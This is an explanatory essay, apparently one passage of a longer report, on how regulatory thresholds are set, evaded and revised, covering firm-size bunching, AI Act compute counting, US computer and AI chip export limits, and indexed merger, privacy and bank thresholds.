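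Wikimedia said that to stay out of Category 1, it might have to shut out about three quarters of Wikipedia's UK readers or switch off important features. A threshold based on reach can be a poor fit for a site with millions of readers but no commercial reason to promote harmful posts. Category 1 also requires certain features, which were supposed to narrow it, but they were defined so broadly that an encyclopedia could have them.

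Like Amazon, Wikimedia failed to get a court to reject the threshold. Mr Justice Johnson dismissed its case in August 2025, before the regulator, Ofcom, had decided Wikipedia's category. But he warned that Ofcom and the government did not have permission to run a system that would seriously hinder Wikipedia, and he left room for another challenge if they ran one.

### French firms with 49 employees

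Firms can also avoid a duty by staying small. Economists look for this by plotting the number of firms at each size. Without a threshold, the number should fall smoothly as size increases. If many firms are just below a threshold and unusually few are just above it, a pattern called bunching, the firms below it are probably avoiding the duty.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines French firms from 1995 to 2007. Firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow stricter rules on mass layoffs. The number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees.

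The economists estimated the cost using a model in which better managers run larger firms. When the law makes growth past 49 employees more expensive, some managers who would have hired a few more people stop at 49. Others grow past the threshold but hire fewer workers than they otherwise would. The economists inferred the cost of the rules from both the bulge of firms below 50 employees and the shortage of larger firms.

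"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labour rules that apply from 50 employees cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. In the main version of its model, where wages can't fall enough to offset this, the rules reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP. If wages could fall freely, the loss was 1.3%, so more than half of the 3.4% depends on the assumption about wages rather than on firms staying below the threshold. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained because they faced less competition for staff.

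Some of these firms may have been larger than they declared. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the numbers that firms declared with payroll records. The drop at 50 was much weaker in the payroll data, and the paper attributed most of the drop in declared numbers to under-reporting. If that is right, the economic loss is much smaller than the model implies, but the law was still failing, because firms with more than 50 employees were avoiding the duties by declaring fewer.

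### Banks below $10 billion

American banks bunch just below $10 billion in assets. Above that size, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises them, and the Durbin Amendment caps the fees they earn on debit card payments. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2022), Alvero, Ando and Xiao used the bunching to estimate what the Dodd-Frank rules cost. They compared banks' actual sizes with the smooth pattern they would expect without thresholds, then calculated how large the cost must be to make a bank give up that much growth.

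Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, reports Alvero, Ando and Xiao's estimates of the cost to a bank as 0.41% of annual profits for crossing $10 billion in assets and 0.11% for crossing $50 billion. He also puts the second cost at about $4.16 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the percentage. A bank with $50 billion in assets might earn $500 million a year, and 0.11% of that is only about $550,000. Alvero, Ando and Xiao stress that the costs are substantial but much lower than banks say. Their finding is a useful check on lobbying, because a bank has reason to exaggerate in a survey but loses profit if it stays small unnecessarily.

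Lost card fees, which are not part of the direct cost of compliance, may explain much of the bunching at $10 billion, since a bank that crosses the line loses income on every debit card payment. Zywicki describes banks that slow their growth or rearrange their assets, and others that merge so that they pass the threshold by a wide margin and can spread the cost. Technology companies that offer bank accounts also have reason to choose partner banks below $10 billion, which can still collect the higher fees.

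### Would a higher threshold reduce bunching?

When firms bunch just below a threshold, its opponents have a strong argument because they can point to actual firms that have stopped growing to stay under it. Raising the threshold would immediately help those firms, but if the duties stay the same, other firms will eventually hold back below the new one.

A rough calculation shows what would change. In many industries, the number of firms above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. If k/S firms are larger than S, the number between 90% and 100% of a threshold at S is

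k/(0.9S) − k/S ≈ 0.11k/S.

Doubling the threshold halves the number of firms just below it, but each is twice as large, so the total amount of business near the threshold stays about the same.

A higher threshold can still reduce the damage if the duties have a fixed cost, because larger firms can absorb it more easily. A report that costs $1 million to prepare is a good reason for a small bank to stop growing, but not for a huge one. This doesn't apply if the cost rises with the firm's size, like the 2.3% labour tax in the French estimate. France has since tried a different remedy, a 2019 law under which many duties apply only after a firm has been above a threshold for five years in a row, so hiring one more person has less effect. The same law raised the threshold for several duties from 20 employees to 50, which may have made the jump at 50 bigger.

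Bunching also measures only what a rule costs firms, not how much it protects anyone, so it can't show by itself that a threshold is too low. Zywicki, who criticizes many of these thresholds, accepts that they can be useful if legislators explain their purpose and keep them up to date. His paper comes from the International Center for Law & Economics, which discloses funding from companies with interests on both sides of the issues it covers.

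Technology companies can also design products to stay just below a limit, as chip makers did under American export controls. Similar behaviour by AI developers would be hard to detect. For models whose developers disclose little, Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are too rough to show whether models cluster just below 10^25 FLOP.

### What counts as training compute

AI developers have more room than banks to dispute the count, because training a model involves much more than one long run. A developer may also generate artificial training data, merge several models or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which of these activities count toward the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, developers should generally include all compute that contributes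 to the model's capabilities, with important exceptions.

| Activity | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the models that a developer merges into a new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger "teacher" model used in distillation | No |
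| Training separate models that score outputs during training | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

The exception for teacher models can make an enormous difference. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher with a trillion parameters, and the teacher then writes a trillion tokens of private training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. The developer trains a smaller model with 50 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including the teacher's. The count for the smaller model is

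Synthetic data: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The smaller model is at half the threshold. If the developer had to include the teacher's training, the total would be about 1.05 × 10^26, more than ten times the threshold.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole. They want developers to count everything that goes into producing the final system, including teacher models. They report that the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, while the Frontier Model Forum, a group that represents large AI companies, recommended leaving them out. The final guidelines are closer to the industry's position on this point. That choice has a practical justification, because a developer that pays to use another company's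 model usually can't know how much compute was used to train it. But Casper and colleagues have the better argument when a company trains both models itself, since it then knows how much compute it used.

A company could also lower its count by publishing its own synthetic data, if the rules exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. That exclusion makes sense because a developer often can't tell how somebody else produced the data. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators should still count open resources that the same developer released shortly before, for example within six months. Publishing the data would also give it to competitors, so companies may not find this very attractive.

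The two sets of rules also differ on safety work. The Commission does not count compute used for tests, but it counts all compute that directly changes the model's parameters, including compute used to train the model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would exclude work that only reduces risk, so that the count gives developers no reason to skip it. They admit that such work is hard to separate from work that also makes a model more capable, and they would require developers to justify each exclusion in an itemised report that regulators can audit.

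Compute counts are imprecise even when developers report them honestly. Developers can estimate compute from their chips or from the size of the model and its training data, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25. This allowance is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it makes it uncertain which side of the threshold a model is on when its reported figure is close.

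The guidelines set a second, lower threshold for when a model counts as general-purpose. A model that can generate language, images or video normally qualifies above 10^23 FLOP. The draft threshold was 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it after a one-month consultation, explaining that some of the smaller models it had used as examples came from non-commercial researchers. No legislator voted on the change, because the number appears only in guidance. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 as the threshold in July 2026.

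Guidance is easy to update, but it doesn't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. A developer near the 10^25 threshold could cite the TikTok judgment to argue that the counting method also belongs in a delegated act. The argument might fail, since the judgment depended on the wording of the Digital Services Act. But the judgment shows that a court can reject a sensible method because the Commission adopted it in the wrong form.

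### Models that another company modifies

Companies often train an existing model further for their own purposes. If they all had to take on the original developer's duties, a hospital that adapted a model to summarise medical notes might face the same rules as OpenAI. But if none did, a company could change a model substantially without anyone being responsible for the result.

The Commission normally treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as went into the original. The threshold is relative because the same amount of new training data takes more compute on a larger model. If the original is a model with systemic risk, a company that passes the threshold also takes on the duties for such models. The Commission admits that few modifications are currently that large.

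If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the limit based on its actual compute would be ten times higher. A company that wants to modify a very large model therefore benefits from knowing the model's training compute, which the original developer may prefer to keep secret.

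The one-third rule can also let a company push a model past 10^25 FLOP without becoming its provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company has added only 22% of the original compute, so it normally doesn't become the provider. If the original developer had done the same extra training, all of it would have counted towards the developer's total, and the developer would have had to notify the Commission.

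Compute is also a weak measure of how much a modification matters. Casper and colleagues note that modest further training can substantially change what a highly capable model does. A company might need only a tiny fraction of the original compute to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The one-third rule spares thousands of ordinary businesses from duties they couldn't sensibly carry out, but it would almost never cover that kind of modification.

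## How governments kept revising export limits on computing power

The EU's compute threshold for AI models is a few years old, and legislators haven't changed it yet. American export law has set limits on computing power since at least 1992, and officials have revised them repeatedly. Exporters need a government licence to sell computers above a set speed to certain countries, because a computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a nuclear weapon.

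### Millions of theoretical operations per second

Until 2006 the Commerce Department measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The figure described what the processors could do in principle, not how fast they would run a particular program.

In January 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1 countries, mostly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while buyers in tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could get almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, whose 50 countries included China, Russia, India and Israel. At first, civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. Officials later raised the military limit to 6,500, and in August 2000 they merged the two limits. The table gives the civilian limit for tier 3, except for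 the first two figures, which predate the tiers.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Other computers of the time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Supercomputers a few years earlier: low hundreds |
| 1994 | 1,500 | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Widely sold machines: 4,000 to 5,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Clusters of ordinary parts: up to 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | – |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
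| January 2001 | 85,000 | New mass-market chip: 6,100 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Intel's Itanium chip: 6,500 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | Most new desktops in 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 |

From 1992 to 2002 the limit rose by a factor of 974, almost doubling every year on average. Some increase was clearly necessary, because if officials had left the limit at 195 MTOPS, a typical new desktop computer in 2004 would have exceeded it at least thirtyfold.

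### Whether buyers could get the machines elsewhere

American computer makers pressed for higher limits throughout this period. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explained the industry's argument to Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The companies argued that if they couldn't sell a computer to a customer in China, a foreign company would, so the limits reduced American sales without keeping computers from anyone. They also argued that lower sales would leave them less money for research, and that the country could eventually lose its technical lead as a result.

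Export law already had a test for the first part of this argument, called foreign availability. A product meets it if buyers in a restricted country can freely get something comparable from non-American suppliers, in large enough quantities to make the American restriction pointless. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) applied this test to the 1996 increase, and the results didn't support the industry's argument. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. The few Japanese, German and British competitors were based in countries with similar export controls, and China, India and Russia built only small numbers of weaker machines. American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries, according to a summary of GAO's testimony, also called *Export Controls*.

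The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. It preferred to consider whether a type of computer, including American models, had become too common worldwide to track. This makes some sense, since a second-hand computer can cross a border unnoticed regardless of who made it. But the industry can pass this test much more easily, because a manufacturer can make its computers harder to control by selling more of them. Nobody specified how common a computer had to be, and GAO pointed out in 2000 that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

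The 1996 increase relied heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO found no data or analysis to support this. The study suggested, for example, that a model might become hard to track after anywhere from 200 to several thousand sales. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study called uncontrollable. After the increase, approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

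Later increases followed the companies' product plans. In August 2000 the administration expected computers with eight processors and a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the limit at 28,000. The January 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the speed of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. According to IT World Canada, GAO concluded that the administration had relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations.

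These two increases far outpaced improvements in ordinary chips. Between August 2000 and January 2002, the speed of a fast processor roughly doubled, but the limit rose nearly sevenfold. Most of the difference came from changing the benchmark from a server with eight processors to one with 32. The larger servers were real products, but the administration could justify a higher limit whenever a company planned to put more processors in one server.

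The sales at stake were fairly small. McLoughlin and Fergusson put American exports of computers and components to China at $780 million in 2004, about 3% of the worldwide total. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to $35 million that fiscal year. Companies might have sold more without the limit, but given these figures, it seems unlikely that the limit threatened the industry's technical lead.

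### The 1997 law on notice to Congress

Soon after the 1996 increase, 17 American computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export law and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress responded to such cases in November 1997 in its annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998.

The law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. The report had to cover whether comparable machines were available from other countries, all potential military uses of such machines, and how those uses could affect national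 security.

The waiting period applied to notification, not to the licensing limit. When President Clinton raised the licensing limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the change took effect immediately, but exporters still had to notify the Commerce Department of sales of computers above 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001. In October 2000, Congress shortened the notice period to 60 days. President Bush's increase of January 2002 took effect about two months after he announced it.

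The reports that Congress received were poor. The one for August 2000 mentioned only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers up to the new limit, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the administration was releasing for civilian buyers. Defense Department officials said they lacked the resources for their own review, so they had taken three of ten categories from an older study. GAO also found the later increases badly justified, in *Export Controls* (2001), another report of the same title (2002) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

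None of these criticisms stopped an increase. Congress had required reasons for raising the limit but attached no consequence to bad ones, so a president could send an incomplete report, wait out the notice period and raise the limit anyway. In 2006 the Defense Department argued that a complete list of military uses was impractical because there were too many and computers changed too quickly. This is plausible, but GAO found no sign that the administration had told Congress so or asked it to change the law.

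The 1997 law made it hard to abolish the limit altogether, although raising it remained easy. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on these computers, but he kept them because the law required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions.

### Clusters and the wrong unit

By 2000 buyers could legally get around the limit by building a cluster, a group of ordinary computers networked so that each can work on part of a problem. GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

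The limit may still have slowed some military projects. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software staff had to schedule work and move data by hand. In 1998, government agencies had also given GAO no evidence that countries of concern had illegally increased the power of machines they bought from the United States.

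MTOPS had also become a poor measure of a single computer. The figure depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and did not reflect how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Participants at a 1997 Defense Department meeting had found that the real performance of some systems differed from the calculated figure by a factor of two. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, all recommended dropping the unit. CSIS believed that no single number could adequately measure a modern system. Supporters of MTOPS answered that an imperfect measure was better than none.

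The government took another five years to replace the unit. The new one, the weighted teraflop, counts trillions of floating-point operations per second and gives more weight to processors that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Officials set the limit at 0.75 but couldn't document why they had chosen it over other values. The change also loosened the controls. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and all but one of them could have gone to countries such as China and Russia without a licence under the new limit. The new unit probably didn't solve the problem of clusters, since GAO had warned in 2000 that none of the alternative measures then under study would.

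### AI chips since October 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set limits for the chips used to train AI. An exporter needed a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip met two conditions: a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

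312 × 16 = 4,992.

The A100's connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip just met both conditions. Connection speed mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. In effect, the Bureau was trying to deal with the clusters that had undermined the MTOPS limit.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market with the same processing speed but a slower connection of 400 gigabytes per second. It made a similar version of its next chip, the H100. Both versions were legal, and Chinese companies could still use them to train large models, though somewhat less efficiently.

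The Bureau rewrote the limits a year later. It dropped the connection test, so a slower connection no longer exempted a fast chip. It also added a measure of processing power relative to the chip's area, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling several smaller chips instead of one large one. Exporters also had to notify the government about certain chips just below the licensing threshold, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm added that, according to the press, companies should expect further updates at least once a year.

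Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new lower limits, 2,400. The H20 was slow for training but had very fast memory, which helps a finished model answer questions. The chip limits therefore have a similar gap to the training thresholds in AI law, since both are aimed more at training than at the computation a model does afterwards.

### The licensing changes of 2025 and 2026

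In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, but left the published limits unchanged. By the summer, officials had reversed course and said they would grant the licences. JD Supra reports that on 8 December President Trump announced that American companies could also sell China two much more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, if the government received a 25% fee.

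The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the new policy. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. To qualify, the chip must have a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter can ship at most half as many units of the product to China as to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

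*BIS Reverses Course*, by the technology vendor Introl, lists scores of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X. The new threshold is therefore only 1% above the score of the MI325X, which the president had already decided to allow. As in 2000 and 2002, officials apparently chose a number to fit a product.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, defended the change by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Computer makers made the same argument in the 1990s. The argument is a good reason to stop restricting a chip that everyone can already get, but a weaker one when the chip is still useful for training advanced models. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, attributes the decision to "relentless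 lobbying" by Nvidia. That may be right, but the government also had a financial reason to approve the sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also tightened its limits. Chinese companies could avoid the chip limits by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. In November 2026 its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licensing requirement to chips for data centres abroad that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It exempted systems that recommend products or posts. It also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. Finally, it formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025.

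Computing power counts as significant above a total score of 12 million, added up across linked data centres, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains. About 758 H200 chips would reach that total. For 16-bit numbers, the limit can be converted into the unit that AI laws use:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

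10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 1.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 154 days.

A Chinese company that rented just under the limit would need about five months to train a model at the EU's threshold, and more than four years to train one of 10^26 FLOP, even if the chips ran constantly at their rated speed. The limit should therefore make it hard to train the largest models at a single site, though a company might rent from several data centres that aren't linked.

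### What frequent revision did

The Bureau can make these changes quickly because export law exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. The November rule skipped much of the normal process, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It took effect three days after the Bureau released it, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the 12 million limit and how the Bureau counts towards it.

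Frequent revision kept the limits from becoming absurd, and in 2023 it let officials close, within about a year, the gap that Nvidia had used for the A800. But it also always gave companies another revision to lobby for. Officials used the companies' forecasts to choose the new numbers because the companies knew the most about future products. The MTOPS limit only went up, while the chip limits have moved in both directions. This may be because many in Congress now see China's progress in AI as a threat and push for tighter controls as hard as chip makers push for looser ones.

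The larger mistake was that officials never worked out what the limit should protect against. GAO recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department study which countries could use which computers for military purposes, and in 2006 it was still waiting for that study. Without it, officials could compare a proposed limit only with the computers on the market. Those computers kept getting more powerful, so the comparison always favoured raising the limit.

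### Goods and training runs

Some of these lessons from export limits are hard to apply to AI model rules. A chip has fixed specifications that a laboratory can test before export, whereas a training run takes place inside a company over weeks or months, and the regulator relies mostly on the developer's own count of operations. A training threshold also counts total operations rather than speed, so a developer can cross it with slower chips by using more of them or running them for longer.

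The argument about foreign availability is also much weaker for AI models. A limit on selling computers to China achieves little if China can buy the same machines from Japan, but a duty to test a new model for dangerous capabilities reduces the risk from that model even if a foreign developer has released a similar one untested. American and European developers can complain that the cost of the duty puts them at a disadvantage.

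An excessive increase is harder to correct in an export limit than in a training threshold. Russia agreed to move the American computers out of its nuclear weapons laboratory only after two years of negotiation. Legislators who raise a training threshold too far can lower it again and require developers to test the models they still control, although they can't recall a model whose weights the developer has already published.

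## Automatic adjustment and delegated power to change the number

American officials could revise the export limits whenever they liked, and they often chose a new number to suit a company's next product. Legislators can leave officials less discretion. Under indexation, a formula adjusts the number in line with a published measure such as inflation. Under delegation, legislators let an official change the number, sometimes only within narrow limits. Either way, the legislature doesn't have to pass a new law each time the number becomes outdated.

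### Merger notification and national income

American companies could once complete a merger before the government challenged it. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls that El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and that the government's challenge then lasted 17 years. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required companies to notify the government of a large merger and wait before completing it, but exempted most deals below about $15 million.

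In 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, starting in 2001, and tied it to gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents produce. The U.S. Code compares the latest fiscal year with the one that ended on 30 September 2003:

threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in fiscal year 2003)

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that review mergers, does the calculation every year. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the current threshold as $133.9 million, about 2.7 times the original $50 million. For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, companies have to notify the government only if they also exceed certain sales or asset thresholds, which also follow GNP.

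The formula can also lower the threshold. *HSR Filing Thresholds Decrease for First Time* (Schneider, 2010) reports that it fell from $65.2 million to $63.4 million after the financial crisis, and JD Supra (2021) reports another fall after the pandemic. Companies are unlikely to have lobbied for either cut, and Congress didn't have to vote for them.

The choice of index has a large effect over time. The formula uses nominal GNP, which rises with real economic growth as well as with prices, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019) notes. The FTC's notice shows the difference in merger filing fees, where Congress indexed the size brackets to GNP and the fees themselves to consumer prices. In three years the brackets rose by 17% and the largest fee by 9%. The main threshold would now be a little under $90 million instead of $133.9 million if Congress had tied it to consumer prices.

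### What the 2000 increase did

The increase to $50 million suddenly exempted thousands of deals, which gave economists a way to measure what notification had been doing. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied American mergers from 1994 to 2011. He compared deals that became exempt in 2001 with larger deals that always required notification. In each group he also compared horizontal mergers, between companies in the same industry, with all other mergers. If H is the change in the number of horizontal mergers after 2001 and N is the change in the number of others, then

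effect = (H − N) for newly exempt deals − (H − N) for larger deals.

Wollmann found a sharp rise only in small mergers between companies in the same industry. General enthusiasm for buying competitors would also have increased larger mergers of this kind, and general enthusiasm for small deals would have increased other small mergers, so neither explains the rise. Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero.

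Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates the effect at 324 additional horizontal mergers a year. Over ten years, the companies bought in these mergers had revenue of roughly $50 billion. Excluding software companies barely changes the result, and neither does excluding deals above $150 million, which might be a poor comparison for small ones.

In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann couldn't look for bunching just below $50 million, because companies like round prices. He counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in any nearby $100,000 interval. The law also forbids companies from adjusting a price to avoid notification. But they can withhold the price, and Wollmann found that they did so more often after 2001. By the end of the period, mergers with undisclosed prices had risen by nearly 50% relative to mergers with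 disclosed prices.

Stapp accepts that the increase led to more mergers but not that they did harm. The industry codes in the data are often far broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two companies with the same code may not be rivals. The government also blocked very few mergers in either period, averaging 13 a year before the change and nine after it. Wollmann himself says that the study doesn't weigh the harm from consolidation against the benefits of a higher threshold. However, the objection about industry codes is weaker than it looks, because broad codes should blur the difference between the two kinds of merger rather than create one. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a separate study of the same reform, also finds a shift towards deals within an industry, though towards larger deals as well.

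Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* later found evidence of harm in one industry, kidney dialysis. About 4,000 American clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them in deals too small to report. When a reported deal would have left patients with very little local choice, the FTC nearly always made the buyer sell clinics. It almost never did so for unreported deals, even those that created a monopoly. After unreported deals that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rates fell by two percentage points, from 86%.

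Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in extra government costs, not counting what companies would have spent on filing. Dialysis is unusual because the government sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality. In hospitals, average price increases look much the same after reported and unreported mergers. But the dialysis results show that a small deal can be dangerous when the market is local.

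This evidence suggests that updating a threshold for inflation can change a law's practical effect. Consumer prices roughly tripled between 1976 and 2000, so most of the increase from $15 million to $50 million only restored the threshold's original value. But inflation had meanwhile brought deals that were smaller and smaller in real terms under review, and some of that review was apparently useful. Indexation has since kept those deals exempt and, in most years, exempted slightly larger ones. It can't correct for the fact that a deal's price is a poor measure of how many competitors remain in a town.

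### Privacy revenue and the EU's population

California's Consumer Privacy Act covers companies whose annual revenue exceeds a threshold, originally $25 million. Officials must adjust the threshold for consumer prices in January of every odd-numbered year. In January 2025 it rose by 6.5%, to $26.625 million. Prices had risen by more than 20% since the law took effect in 2020, so the adjustment made up for only part of the inflation. The Act also covers companies that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, but that number isn't adjusted automatically. In 2020, California voters raised it from 50,000 as part of a larger ballot measure.

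The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users changes only if the EU's population rises or falls by 5% from its 2020 level of about 447 million. The population has grown by only about 1% since then, so the threshold hasn't changed and may not for decades. If the population did grow by 5%, the Commission would set the threshold at a tenth of the new population, rounded to the nearest million. That would be 47 million, just above the 46.6 million users that Roblox declared in 2026.

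| Threshold | Follows | Adjustment | Original and current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger notification | Nominal GNP | Every year | $50 million; $133.9 million |
| California privacy law | Consumer prices | Every two years | $25 million; $26.625 million |
| EU very large platforms | EU population | After a 5% change | 45 million users; unchanged |

Population is a good index for a law about reach, and companies can't influence it. The Commission has almost no discretion to change the threshold, so companies that want a different outcome have to dispute how the Commission counts their users, as Zalando did.

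### Indexing American bank thresholds

American banks want indexation because inflation and growth keep pushing them over thresholds. In November 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, agreed to index thresholds in some of its own rules. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* ties these thresholds to a consumer price index. They will rise every two years, or sooner if prices have risen by more than 8% since the last adjustment. The FDIC argued that a bank shouldn't face new duties only because prices have gone up. It couldn't change thresholds set by Congress in statutes.

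The FDIC received more than 100 comment letters, mostly from community banks. Many of the banks liked the plan, but several commenters wanted an index that rises faster, such as nominal gross domestic product (GDP), a measure very close to GNP. One wanted increases above inflation because the number of banks had fallen. Another warned that many small adjustments could add up to deregulation, and others worried that the FDIC would perpetuate arbitrary numbers without asking whether they had ever been right. The FDIC kept consumer prices as its index, but it admitted that it had set a few of the new starting numbers, including those for audits, partly for other reasons.

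The supporters of GDP may do better at the Federal Reserve, where Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, suggested in January 2026 that nominal GDP be the basis for updating the thresholds for large banks. The Chinese newspaper 证券时报, in *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), relayed a Reuters report from September that the Fed was considering higher thresholds for banks that are not among the most globally important. The highest would rise from $700 billion in assets to about $960 billion, and the lowest, for some requirements, from $100 billion to about $150 billion.

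The first increase is 37% and the second is 50%, although both supposedly reflect the same economic growth since 2019. Rounding may explain the difference, but it would determine whether the extra requirements apply to a bank with $140 billion in assets.

GDP is a defensible index for these rules. They exist because a large bank's failure could damage the whole economy, and a bank with $700 billion in assets is a smaller part of the economy than it would have been in 2019. Silicon Valley Bank, with $209 billion in assets, would still have been above the lower threshold. But the damage from its failure depended on how fast depositors fled and how well supervisors had done their work, neither of which improves when GDP grows.

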